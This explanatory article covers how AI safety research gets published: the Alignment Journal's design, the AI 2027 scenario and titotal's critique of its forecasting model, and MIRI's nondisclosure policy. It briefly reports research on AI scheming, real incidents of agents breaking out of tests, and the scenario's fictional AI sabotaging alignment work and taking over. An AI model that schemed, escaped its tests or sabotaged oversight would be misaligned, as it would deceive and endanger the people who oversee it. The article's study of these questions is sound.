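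Speed is the other reason for publishing informally. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety research organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months at the frontier of AI are "like three years in the rest of the world". Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center described colleagues who expect human-level AI within two years and can't see why they should spend time writing. The state of peer review in machine learning also gives researchers little reason to seek it. Reviewing is difficult, unpaid and compulsory for many authors, and so many reviewers have handed the job to ChatGPT that ICML, a leading conference, expanded its ethics rules to condemn the practice.

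Most machine-learning researchers now post preprints, and they have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before it starts. Companies have also started publishing in a forum style. OpenAI's alignment team opened a blog, which OpenAI's *Hello World* describes as a lab notebook for ideas "too early, too narrow, or too fast-moving for a full paper". Self-publication is therefore common across the field, and the AI safety community stands out because its members also train, fund and often live with one another.

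Transformer's main complaint is that ideas inside this circle don't get enough scrutiny. Researchers in natural language processing have complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what individual parts of a neural network do, ignore mainstream venues and reinvent existing methods. A 2025 paper compared research on scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims, with the ape-language studies of fifty years earlier, in which researchers read too much into what their animals did. It warned that most papers claiming to find scheming came from a small set of overlapping authors, all of whom already believed that human-level AI could be near. By 2026 companies were reporting real incidents of AI agents breaking out of their tests, so the worry about scheming has held up better than the comparison suggests, but the warning about a small group checking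 its own work still stands.

Publishing outside peer review can also reduce trust. Krueger wrote that some unsupported claims on LessWrong lead established academics to decide that its members are very confident about things they know little about. Transformer adds that peer review and years of training earn scientists a good deal of public trust, and cites a Pew survey in which most Americans were confident that scientists act in the public interest. The survey asked about scientists in general, so it doesn't show that people trust a refereed paper on AI more than an unrefereed one, or that they notice the difference.

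Peer review also wouldn't fix one of the worst problems reported in the article, because referees can only judge what a company lets its researchers submit. A former OpenAI researcher said the company set a "much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. Another former employee described policy, communications and legal staff combing through drafts for anything unflattering.

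### A journal for work that fits nowhere else

In early 2026 Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay announced that they were setting up the Alignment Journal to combine a forum's speed with the standing of a good journal. In April Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues (2026), in *An Alignment Journal*, described problems with each of the existing venues for alignment research. Traditional journals are slow and expensive, and their editors often don't know the alignment literature. Machine-learning conferences favour short-term gains in what systems can do, and rely on a limited pool of rushed reviewers. Workshops filter poorly, cost a lot to attend and don't count as formal publications in job applications. Forums and preprints are very quick, but experts rarely review any but the most popular work.

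The best independent support for the point about conferences came from a neighbouring field. In October 2026 the editors of the Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) dropped the single yearly deadline of its associated conference and now take papers all year. They explained that when every paper needs reviewers at the same moment, editors end up choosing whoever is available instead of whoever knows the subject. The Alignment Journal's founders had therefore diagnosed a real problem, but existing venues can also solve it themselves. A LessWrong commenter had been suspicious of starting a separate alignment journal for much this reason, and preferred to concentrate on existing institutions.

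Reforming other venues wouldn't help all the work the Alignment Journal's founders want to publish. Theoretical alignment research often contains no experiment and improves no benchmark, so machine-learning reviewers have little to judge it by, and it may be too technical for a philosophy journal. That may be why MIRI's paper on corrigibility was published only at a workshop.

The editors want papers that would still matter if you deleted every mention of a particular model, dataset or benchmark. A paper could contribute a theorem, a proof that something is impossible, a formal framework, or a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong". Experiments are welcome if they test such a claim. So are negative results, including failed attempts to make an idea precise, provided the author can say why they failed.

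The Alignment Journal's editors judge papers by correctness, insight and value. A paper's claims have to be sound, with any serious caveat displayed prominently, if necessary in the abstract. The paper has to improve people's understanding of intelligent systems, but it needn't be strictly new, so a good synthesis can qualify. The value criterion is unusually demanding, because at least some alignment researchers should find the paper the most valuable thing they could read now. The editors think a paper that might merely be useful to somebody someday is better suited to arXiv.

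The editors expect to reject some submissions without sending them to reviewers: benchmark papers, reports on a model's internals that make no formal claim about what such findings can establish, surveys without much synthesis, and position essays with no strong technical or conceptual contribution. For now they are also unlikely to consider papers on the governance, ethics or social effects of AI.

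By these rules, the 2016 Berkeley paper on a game between a person and a robot would fit easily. Bostrom's paper on orthogonality and instrumental convergence probably would too, since philosophers can say exactly what would make either thesis false. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which listed open questions and had no results, would be a harder case, and Yudkowsky's story about the burning building would not fit as written. The argument the public hears, that AI could soon kill everyone and governments should act, is mostly outside the journal's scope. The journal can lend authority to some of its premises, such as the claim that an AI system might come to resist correction, but people will still have to make the whole argument elsewhere.

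A reader asked early on whether the journal would have room for very speculative work, since he thought most of the key questions about alignment were philosophical. One of the founders answered that seeming even slightly soft could hurt a new technical journal. The scope the editors published in September includes moral philosophy, but only where it bears on alignment.

Every submission to the Alignment Journal must already be on a recognised preprint server, a step that Brauner recommended in 2022. The founders have made an exception for kinds of paper that the appropriate server won't take. The exception is needed because arXiv's computer science moderators announced in October 2025 that they would no longer accept surveys and position papers that hadn't passed peer review elsewhere.

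### A second abstract, by a reviewer

The Alignment Journal's most original feature is that it will print two abstracts with each paper, one by the authors and one by a reviewer. Most journals ask several experts to spend days on a paper and then tell readers only that it was good enough to publish. Some conferences publish the whole exchange between authors and reviewers, but readers have to work through arguments that they may have settled later, and people are less frank in public.

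The reviewer's abstract, which the website now calls a review summary, should tell potential readers whether the paper is worth their time. It describes the paper's content, caveats and weaknesses, how the paper relates to earlier work, and who would benefit from it. The editors ask reviewers to explain flaws instead of just calling a paper weak. Authors don't have to agree with the abstract, but if they can't persuade the reviewer or the editor to change something they object to, they can withdraw the paper, and nothing is published.

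Riedel and MacKinlay's team had tried this on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference on the mathematics of alignment. One of the papers, by Aryeh Brill, is a good test because a campaigner could easily misuse it. In Brill's mathematical model, an AI system divides a limited capacity between specialised and general skills. He writes in the abstract that general capabilities "emerge abruptly at a threshold model scale", which anyone worried about a sudden leap in AI could quote.

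The reviewer, Rif A. Saurous, agreed that this was the most important result, but explained what the model leaves out. Nothing in it learns. It calculates the best way to divide a fixed capacity, and ignores the training process and how much data is available. The paper doesn't explain why many general skills should appear at once, and nobody yet knows which values to give the model's parameters or how far to trust it. A journalist can learn all this from a few paragraphs of the review instead of a long conversation with an expert.

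The founders had worried that authors and reviewers would argue over the wording, but they reported very little arguing. That is encouraging, although the authors' papers had already been accepted, so they had little reason to argue. The format is also limited because only accepted papers get a summary. A reader who comes across a bad preprint will find no warning from the reviewers who rejected it, unless one of them posts one.

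### Who knows whose name

Reviewers who sign their reports have a reason to be careful, but a junior researcher may not dare to criticise a famous one. The founders therefore propose keeping reviewers anonymous to authors, and the discussion private, during the review. If the editors accept the paper, they publish the reviewers' names unless there is a special reason not to, and the reviewers can choose whether to sign the summary. If the editors reject it, the reviewers stay anonymous, but the authors may make the discussion public if they think they were treated unfairly.

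This gives reviewers a reason to do good work on papers they like. But as the founders admit, anonymity still protects a reviewer who wants to get a good paper rejected. Publishing the exchange after a rejection partly addresses this, though authors may hesitate to publicize that a journal turned them down.

Reviewers know who the authors are. The founders consider hiding authors' names "hopeless" because most papers are already online as preprints and an AI system can guess who wrote the rest. They are probably right, but reviewers may be more lenient with well-known authors. Hadfield-Menell, who appealed to blind review in his dispute with LessWrong, is now one of the journal's senior editors.

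The editors also list the papers under review on the website, where any researcher can volunteer to review one. Forums work well partly because people comment on what interests them, and the editors want the same enthusiasm from reviewers. Volunteers may have an agenda, so editors assess their expertise like anyone else's. The list also lets outsiders work out which papers were never published.

### Paying reviewers

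Academics normally review papers without pay. The Alignment Journal's founders consider expert attention the scarcest resource in publishing and propose to pay reviewers for it, probably $500 to $2,000 a review. Under one possible formula they gave, a reviewer would get $100 plus $20 per page, excluding appendices, and double that amount for an excellent review. The reviewer would also get $100 for each week the review arrived ahead of a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the summary.

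For a 20-page paper, the basic fee is 100 + 20 × 20, or $500. An ordinary review that arrives one week early earns:

500 + 100 = $600

An excellent review that arrives two weeks early, by the reviewer whom the editor picks to write the summary, earns:

2 × 500 + 2 × 100 + 300 = $1,500

Quality counts for far more than speed in this formula. Each week of delay costs the reviewer $100, and an excellent rating on this paper is worth an extra $500. A reviewer who cares only about money gains by taking another week whenever it raises the chance of that rating by more than 20 percentage points. This tradeoff seems about right for checking proofs, though it makes the fee depend heavily on the editor's opinion.

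The ODYSSEY trial used a simpler and cheaper scheme.

| | Proposed for the journal, 20-page paper | ODYSSEY, any length |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | $500 | $200, if the review was useful |
| Excellent review | $1,000 | $400 |
| Each week early | $100 | Nothing |
| Writing the summary | $300 | $100 |
| Typical total per paper | About $3,000 | About $850 |

The ODYSSEY total assumes an average of two and a half reviews per paper at about $300 each, plus $100 for the summary. The founders think the higher figure is reasonable because a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, including salaries, so reviewing would add 1.5 to 6 percent to that cost. But if the editors also pay for reviews of papers they reject, each published paper will cost them more than $3,000, and in April they hadn't decided what share to accept.

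The trial shows that reviewers will accept such a scheme, but it can't show that money made them better or faster, because there was no group of unpaid reviewers for comparison. The first reports were prompt, though the founders knew that the conference's own deadline could explain this. The reviewers took longer over their later replies to authors, which the founders thought might be a reason to pay for the whole conversation. In April the organisers hadn't yet paid anyone or asked the reviewers what they thought of the arrangement.

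The founders acknowledged that paying reviewers could cause problems. Paying people can weaken their wish to help, as in a well-known study of Israeli day-care centres where more parents came late once there was a fine for it. Reviewers may suspect that editors pay more for favourable reports, or for reports by their friends. Academics elsewhere might see the scheme as another way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money. Many government scientists and foreign students can't accept payment. They can have the fee sent to a charity instead, but that is a weaker incentive.

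AI makes the problem harder, because a reviewer could ask a chatbot for a long, fluent report and claim the fee for it. The journal will let authors and reviewers use AI as much as they like, since a ban would be difficult to enforce, but they remain responsible for what they submit. The editors may buy their own AI report on each paper from a specialist service, for $30 to $50, and show it to reviewers only after they have submitted theirs. The editors could then at least check whether a reviewer had noticed anything the AI missed.

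### Readers outside the field

In the discussion of the first announcement, someone suggested adding a second abstract for journalists. One of the founders replied that increasing popular coverage was "not one of our goals". He thought chasing it could corrupt a journal, and that good science reporters would talk to the authors anyway. But in April, Riedel and colleagues wrote that one failing of workshop papers is that they are rarely useful for telling the public about AI risks, because such communication "prefers peer-reviewed research". They also want the journal to make the best results clear to funders and to researchers in other fields.

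These positions are compatible because the editors won't court the press themselves but expect that people who do will want refereed work to cite. They offered no evidence that such people prefer refereed work, and the success of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" as a preprint counts against it. An official whose consultant searches only Google Scholar might benefit more from the journal, though a preprint would have appeared there too.

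The early announcements also showed how hard it is to address two audiences at once. A commenter said the first one seemed to be written for LessWrong, with phrases such as "credibly status-accruing" that might put off an ordinary academic. The founders replied that they hadn't been aiming at LessWrong and that this was how they talked, but they promised to use more conventional language.

They have had more success in finding editors from both sides. The eight senior editors include Hadfield-Menell of MIT, the neuroscientist Andrew Saxe of University College London, Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford and Vanessa Kosoy, a former research associate at MIRI. The advisory board includes Christiano and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and works on safety at OpenAI. If the aim is to bring in people the forums never reached, this is a better start than the Singularity Institute made in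 2012.

The journal's money still comes from familiar funders. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund is paying for the first year, with some help from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has also supported LessWrong and MIRI. Because the field is so small, editors will often have to judge papers by friends, or papers about their own ideas. In April the founders had not yet written a policy on conflicts of interest, though they have since given some advisers the option of hearing complaints against editors.

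### Opening to everyone

The founders had hoped to take the first submissions in April 2026 at the earliest, but began inviting selected authors only in September. They said then that they would open to everyone in October, and on 22 October MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that anyone could submit a paper. They would eventually like to publish within about a month of submission, three times as fast as Hobbhahn's quickest conference, but don't expect to manage that at first.

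On the same day, the homepage of the Alignment Journal listed four papers under review. One examines the limitations of 23 proposed ways of controlling a superintelligent AI. Another, *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, addresses the fear behind Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump, that a powerful system pursuing almost the right goal could still bring about a catastrophe. It proves under what conditions this would happen in a simplified model, and concludes that designers should limit how hard an AI system optimises instead of relying only on training it well before release. Yudkowsky's readers could answer him within minutes, but this paper needs referees to check its proofs, and it had none on the day the journal opened. Across the four papers, the editors had filled three of the nine places for reviewers.

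## AI 2027: a scenario published without peer review

The claim that AI could soon take over is mostly outside the Alignment Journal's scope, but it had already reached a very large audience as a story by the time the journal opened. On 3 April 2025 a small nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) on a dedicated website. *AI 2027* describes, with dates, how AI might develop up to 2030, and it has two endings and a set of supporting forecasting papers.

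Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, had worked on governance at OpenAI and left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly. Eli Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting competition run by RAND. Thomas Larsen had done research at MIRI, and Romeo Dean was a student at Harvard. Scott Alexander, the blogger behind Slate Star Codex, volunteered to rewrite the text, and his co-authors say that "the fun parts of the story are his".

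### The story and its two endings

A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research. By early 2026 it is improving its algorithms 50 percent faster than it could without AI. In early 2027 its systems can do almost all of its programming, and China steals the latest one. Each system then helps build the next, and by December 2027 they far surpass the best humans at every mental task.

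OpenBrain's researchers find signs that the AI is sabotaging their alignment work. An employee quits and leaks a memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, the committee votes to continue. The AI builds successors that share its goals, directs a huge expansion of robot factories, and in 2030 kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company takes a few extra months to switch to a safer way of building AI, which happens to work.

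The authors thought the race ending more likely. On a podcast about AI risk research, in AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland said they wrote the second ending to show what success might look like, and because they feared that a single ending would make them seem more certain than they were. They also tried for some time to write a version in which people spent long enough on alignment to be confident of the result, but couldn't find a plausible version of international politics that would allow it, so even the happy ending depends on luck.

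As with Gwern Branwen's story, the detail in AI 2027 makes the scenario as a whole less likely. Lifland recalled giving the specific goals he and his coauthors chose for the AI a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent. He puts the chance that a hostile AI would kill everyone at under half, since keeping people alive would take so few of its resources.

### Why a story on a website

Lifland gave two main reasons for writing a scenario. People often said that some sort of AI takeover could happen but didn't work out what it would look like, and he thought a concrete version would give others something to dispute or build on. He also wanted to reach a wide audience, and believed that AI risk feels "more pressing or real" in a story than in an abstract argument. According to the website, definite predictions also let people check years later who was right. The website offers prizes for the best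 alternative scenarios.

Neither reason is an argument against journals as such, which Lifland didn't mention. But few journals would print a short novel with two endings, and the story starts in mid-2025, so a few months of peer review would have made its first predictions useless. Kokotajlo also had some reason to trust this format. In August 2021 he had written a rougher scenario, also without peer review, in which he foresaw American export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million.

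More than 100 people commented on AI 2027 before its release, including dozens of experts on AI technology and governance. The team started in early 2024, wrote the story one period at a time, then scrapped it and began again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis. Bengio recommended the scenario, though he added that "nobody has a crystal ball".

The forecasting papers influenced the story less than most readers probably assumed. Dean estimated early on how much computing power companies would have, and the team used his figures in the story. The forecasts of when AI would automate programming, and how fast it would improve after that, came later. Lifland said moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, so these forecasts mainly explained the team's reasoning. The year 2027 came from Kokotajlo. It was his median when the project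 began, meaning he thought human-level AI was as likely to arrive before then as after. By publication his median had moved to 2028.

### Who read it

A *New York Times* column introduced *AI 2027* on the day it came out, and by the next day The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, had reprinted the column as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). On 15 April Kokotajlo and Lifland discussed the scenario on a podcast from Lawfare, a national security law site (*Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report*, Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025). Within a few weeks the team counted almost a million visitors to the website and 166,000 views of an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. By June a YouTube video about the scenario had millions of views, and in July 80,000 Hours released another that also reached millions. Lifland said the response was around the 90th percentile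 of what he had expected.

The most senior known reader of "AI 2027" is J. D. Vance, the American vice president. In May 2025 he told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*, who had just interviewed Kokotajlo, that he had read it and was worried. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause AI development if it needed to. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. In the scenario, the same argument leads the committee to the ending in which almost everyone dies. Vance clearly understood the race, but there is no sign that the scenario changed his mind about whether to take part in it.

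The text does seem to have influenced less powerful readers. Lifland thinks it led many of the people now entering AI safety to the field and gave them a clearer idea of the danger. One of its harshest critics complained of seeing people base life decisions on it. It also got its authors heard in Washington. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, though by then OpenAI's accidents had given senators other reasons to invite him.

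Lifland said the title led many readers to focus on 2027, and that some were annoyed to learn it wasn't the authors' median forecast. One LessWrong commenter thought the title traded credibility in 2027 for attention in 2025. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a member of the institute complained that most coverage buried the main news, a strong chance that everyone would be dead or as good as dead within six years. The authors' summary of their aims partly supports both complaints, because it promises "predictive accuracy" and doesn't mention extinction.

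### A curve that reaches infinity

The most thorough criticism came from a computational physicist who blogs as titotal. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), posted on 19 June 2025, eleven weeks after the release, is almost as long as the timelines paper it criticizes. It examines only the forecast of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's programming thirty times as fast and thirty times as cheaply.

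The simpler of the forecast's two methods uses a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR takes programming tasks, estimates how long each would take a skilled person, and finds the length at which an AI system succeeds 80 percent of the time. For the best system in early 2025 this "time horizon" was about 15 minutes. The forecasters assumed that it would double in 4.5 months, and gave a probability of about 40 percent to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The second doubling would therefore take 4.1 months and the third 3.7. The time needed for n doublings is:

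months = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ approaches zero, so the total never exceeds 45 months. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon before the end of 2029, whatever time horizon it starts from. When titotal entered a date in 2030, the formula gave a negative number with an imaginary part.

The starting point matters little on this curve. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of ten years. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is a little over 16 doublings from 15 minutes, which take 37 months. If the best AI of 2025 could manage only 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times worse, it would need 52 doublings. Those would take 45 months, only eight months longer. With a constant doubling time, the lower starting point would add more than 13 years. A Reddit user had tried this change in the authors' code, and the most likely date for a superhuman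 coder was still mid-2026.

Titotal acknowledged that the formula might still be a reasonable approximation over a few years, but he found little evidence for it. The authors argued that companies now release models sooner after training them, but that would make recent progress look faster than it was, which counts against the formula. They also thought that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be twice as easy as going from one-hour tasks to one-week tasks. This fits the 10 percent figure, but it was a guess. Because there were only 11 data points, titotal could fit them equally well with another curve that also speeds up. His curve gave a time horizon of a few months in 2030, whereas the authors' kind of curve gave an infinite one.

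He found mistakes in the presentation as well. The supposedly steady "exponential" alternative was not steady, because the model also included AI speeding up research. When the model was run backwards, it showed AI progress in 2025 as 66 percent faster than in 2022, while one of the forecasters had estimated the speedup from AI at 3 to 30 percent. The authors had also been sharing a graph of the predicted curve, adding new AI systems as they came out, but no version of the model had produced that curve. The caption put the shrinkage in doubling time at 15 percent, but the model used 10 percent.

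The authors preferred their second method, which fitted a curve to scores on a test of AI research skills, then added estimates for the abilities that the test leaves out. According to titotal, the code never used the fitted curve, and the forecasters had typed in their own dates, which were quite different from the curve's. Lifland said the curve had "informed" these dates, but a reader would have thought the dates came from the data.

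### The authors' reply

Lifland checked the critique for errors before titotal posted it. He and Kokotajlo publicly thanked titotal, promised to fix most of the mistakes and paid a $500 bounty. They still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, said their forecast was "unfortunately" the best in the world, and challenged others to do better. At first they said the criticism wouldn't change their median much, but they later edited the reply to say the change might be significant.

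Some repairs were already under way. Another reader, Peter Johnson, had pointed out problems with the model before titotal did, though not in a long post. On 8 June Lifland had put a new version online that made the shrinking rate uncertain and moved his median for a superhuman coder to 2030. He then agreed to drop the argument about release dates and accepted that the graph didn't represent the model. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the website saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were later. They replaced the whole model at the end of December.

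The team kept the disputed idea that the curve speeds up in this way. Lifland now gives it a probability of about 90 percent, because he expects AI eventually to beat people at tasks of any length, but he allows a wide range for how quickly the curve bends. By August 2026 the team was giving the most weight to a different quantity, how much AI speeds up programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that it is clearer how large a speedup would amount to full automation, although the time horizon is easier to measure.

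### Should a journal have seen it first?

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, quoted the critique in *Modeling errors in AI doom circles* (2025), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. He had said for years that "AI doom talk needs traditional peer review and formal modeling", and he called the episode a vindication. It is an odd vindication, because the errors were in a formal model that the authors had supplied, and the person who found them, titotal, was a blogger whose own article had not been peer reviewed. titotal also wrongly accused the AI 2027 authors of leaving out a parameter that was in one of their tables, then corrected the article and apologized.

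Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, answered both men in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* (Mowshowitz, 2025). He was grateful for the substance of titotal's critique but disliked the word "bad" in its title, and thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. He was baffled that Cowen took the episode as a reason to submit *AI 2027* to a journal. AI research moves fast, and much of it is published without peer review.

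A commenter replied that Mowshowitz had misunderstood what journals are for, since referees would have given the model the same kind of scrutiny before publication. The commenter argued that few readers of *AI 2027* would ever read titotal. Most had neither the time nor the training to check the supplements, the commenter said, and would assume from the many pages of analysis that the authors knew what they were doing. The commenter added that journals don't prevent later criticism, so the authors could have had both peer review and public critique.

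The strongest argument on either side concerns readers. Almost a million people had visited the site before the critique appeared, and the correction can't have reached more than a fraction of them. In *Thoughts on the AI 2027 discourse*, dynomight writes that people who followed the dispute swung from cheering to demanding peer review. Both reactions were probably too strong, since few people on either side can have checked the model themselves.

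The paper gave almost no equations. A good referee would have asked for the equation behind the curve, and anyone who writes it down can find the 45-month limit with school algebra. The referee would also have asked why the rate was 10 percent and how the curve fitted earlier years. The unused test scores and the unexplained graph were harder to spot without reading the code, which referees seldom do. Even people who looked at the code could miss things. In *The practical value of flawed models*, another blogger recalls setting the probability of the strange curve to about zero because it looked suspicious, without noticing how strange it was.

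Timing is an argument against journal publication. METR published its time-horizon data only in March 2025, so referees could hardly have started before then. At the usual pace, their reports would have arrived in the summer or autumn, after titotal's critique. Review would have caught the errors before the public saw them only if the authors had delayed the forecast, and the scenario would have become dated in the meantime.

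They could have released the story in April and marked the model as a draft, since the story's date didn't depend on the model. Or they could have paid a hostile reader to check the code first. The $500 they gave titotal afterwards equals the basic fee that the Alignment Journal's founders proposed for reviewing a 20-page paper. More than 100 friendly and expert readers had improved the scenario, but apparently nobody was assigned to look for flaws in the model.

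Peer review would have done less about the broader objections. Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, thought the scenario took no account of AI's long history of broken promises, such as the 2012 promise of driverless cars by 2017. Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, argued that the AI in the story becomes vastly more capable while everyone else's defences barely improve. No revision would have settled these disagreements about what the world is like. But a referee could have checked the complaint in Davies's *AI 2027 misrepresents scientific reports* that some of the cited reports contain no evidence for the predictions attached to them.

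### How the forecast has done

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions for 2025. They estimated that, where they had given numbers, progress was about 65 percent as fast as predicted.

| Measure | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
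| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's value | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| 80% time horizon, against a typical run of the model that ends in 2027 | Pace of 1 | 1.04 |
| 80% time horizon, against the graph the authors had shared | Pace of 1 | 0.66 |

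The last two rows show why titotal was right to worry about the graph. By the same measurements, AI was slightly ahead of the model's schedule but a third behind the schedule in the graph, which was the version most people had seen.

The authors got 65 percent by averaging the results by category, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Averaging the predictions individually would have given 75 percent. If the 65 percent pace held, the transition from automated programming to superintelligence, which the story places in 2027, would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors moved that range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff.

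They judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on track, but these were easier to pass, and they admitted that some had already been true when they published. One reader complained that a word like "frequently", describing how often companies would update their models, was too vague to grade. Another objected to their view that AI's ability to help make biological weapons was on schedule. Their evidence was that Anthropic and OpenAI had tightened their precautions, but Anthropic had done so because it couldn't rule out a danger, which is weaker evidence than finding one.

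After publication, Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI moved from 2028 to about 2030, and Lifland's estimates moved one to three years later. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then reported that Kokotajlo's median for fully automated programming had moved forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. One of the authors later noted that AI companies' revenue had pulled further ahead of the scenario. In the scenario, the leading company earns $55 billion a year and is worth $2.5 trillion by the end of 2026. In the model's typical 2027 run, AI has a time horizon of about three working weeks by then. The authors doubt that even these results will show whether the takeoff will begin in 2027.

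## MIRI: from unpublished research to a bestseller

One of MIRI's complaints about *AI 2027* was that most coverage buried the prospect of everyone dying. A few years earlier, MIRI itself had given journalists very little to cover after deciding in 2018 to keep most of its new research private. By 2025 its two best-known figures were touring to promote a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

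### Keeping research private

On 22 November 2018, Nate Soares, who had come to MIRI through LessWrong and now ran the institute, announced a policy he called "nondisclosed-by-default" in *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018). Results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular benefit for safety.

The policy mainly affected work that MIRI had begun the year before. Its staff were writing software to test ideas for designing AI from the start so that people could follow its reasoning. Soares thought systems built with standard machine learning, which adjusts a system's internal numbers until it performs well, would be too opaque to align.

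He called the goal "deconfusion", which means being able to think about a subject without talking nonsense. His example was infinity. At ten, he was as muddled about eight plus infinity as the best mathematicians of 1700 had been. By twenty he wasn't, because he had learned the better concepts that later mathematicians had worked out. He thought people were still muddled about concepts like "optimisation". He compared MIRI's output to the notes of the physicist Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with his findings on electromagnetism before James Clerk Maxwell condensed them into a few equations. Most scientists could skip the notes and wait for the equations.

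Soares also feared that a good theory of alignment might help people build dangerous AI sooner. He compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, which shows how large the error can be. It never makes a calculation faster, so publishing something like it couldn't speed up anyone's AI. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to discovering the methods that can. Soares couldn't tell in advance which of the two MIRI's results would resemble, and finding out might take years, so he preferred to wait before publishing.

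He acknowledged that the danger of publishing depends on how soon advanced AI arrives. If existing methods were already close to producing it, MIRI's ideas would have no time to influence them, so publishing would do little harm. But MIRI's staff disagreed about timing, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if AI came soon.

The fear also hindered the researchers' thinking. Several of them, including Soares, had noticed that they shied away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't had time to think through. They reported thinking more freely in closed rooms and on retreats where nobody expected to share anything. Under the new policy, they could explore an idea before considering whether it was safe.

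Finally, writing for outsiders took time. MIRI had published a paper on logical induction, a way of assigning sensible probabilities to unproven mathematical statements. Soares valued it because it had left its authors less confused, but machine-learning researchers had no use for it, and people who read MIRI's papers often misunderstood why MIRI had done the work. He knew of no venue in AI where researchers could report only that they had become less confused. The founders of the Alignment Journal later tried to fill much the same gap.

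### What privacy cost

Soares acknowledged that MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, to get criticism from outsiders, and to raise money from donors who couldn't see the work. People elsewhere working on the same problems would also not benefit from its results. He expected these drawbacks to be substantial, but thought MIRI could cope with them because money was less scarce than before and many other people were now doing outreach.

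He was right about at least one donor. *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity* (2018), a guide to where to give, described MIRI's mathematics as work that academics were unlikely to produce. Its author had given to MIRI for years but declined to that year because MIRI disclosed so little. MIRI's annual fundraiser opened four days after Soares's announcement and raised $946,981 from 345 donors (MIRI, 2018), well past its first target of $500,000 but about $253,000 short of its second. Donors had many possible reasons to hold back, so the shortfall is poor evidence that the policy put them off.

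MIRI did make exceptions. Evan Hubinger, who now works at Anthropic, joined in 2019 on the understanding that his research would stay public by default.

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push had "largely failed", and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Outsiders can't tell what the nondisclosure policy protected. If the ideas led nowhere, publishing them would probably have been harmless, and critics might have helped MIRI find that out sooner. But the general fear behind the policy was reasonable, since companies later used safety research by Christiano, Amodei and others to make chatbots easier to sell.

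### Policy before research

MIRI spent much of 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan. In January 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced one in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. MIRI would try to get major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, and would explain its reasons to a broad audience. Research would continue, but probably as a lower priority.

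Bourgon had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time. GPT-4 and its predecessor had impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they expected. In a late 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median guess was that human-level AI was nine years away.

He had also been pleasantly surprised by the public. In February 2023 Yudkowsky gave an interview to the podcast *Bankless*, and in March he wrote an essay for *TIME* calling for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. The essay was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Bourgon then attended a private forum at the Senate, where Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened by asking the guests for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to an AI catastrophe. Bourgon thought efforts like these were very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to than any other plan he knew of.

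One of his colleagues dissented in the same post, arguing that MIRI's real strength was research. This colleague wanted technical arguments, backed by experiments where possible, aimed at governments' scientific advisers, regulators and the people who run AI laboratories, and expected a consensus among researchers to achieve more than philosophical arguments addressed to the public, at least over the next one to three years.

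On the EA Forum, one reader asked how MIRI could persuade decision makers by putting its main views in LessWrong posts rather than journals. Another replied that nobody can publish in a journal on demand, and that academic publishing takes ten to a hundred times as long as finding a friendly journalist. A third objected that MIRI had held its views for decades, so lack of time was a poor excuse. That seems right about the main argument, which didn't depend on current news. Speed matters more for comments on a new model or a bill in Congress.

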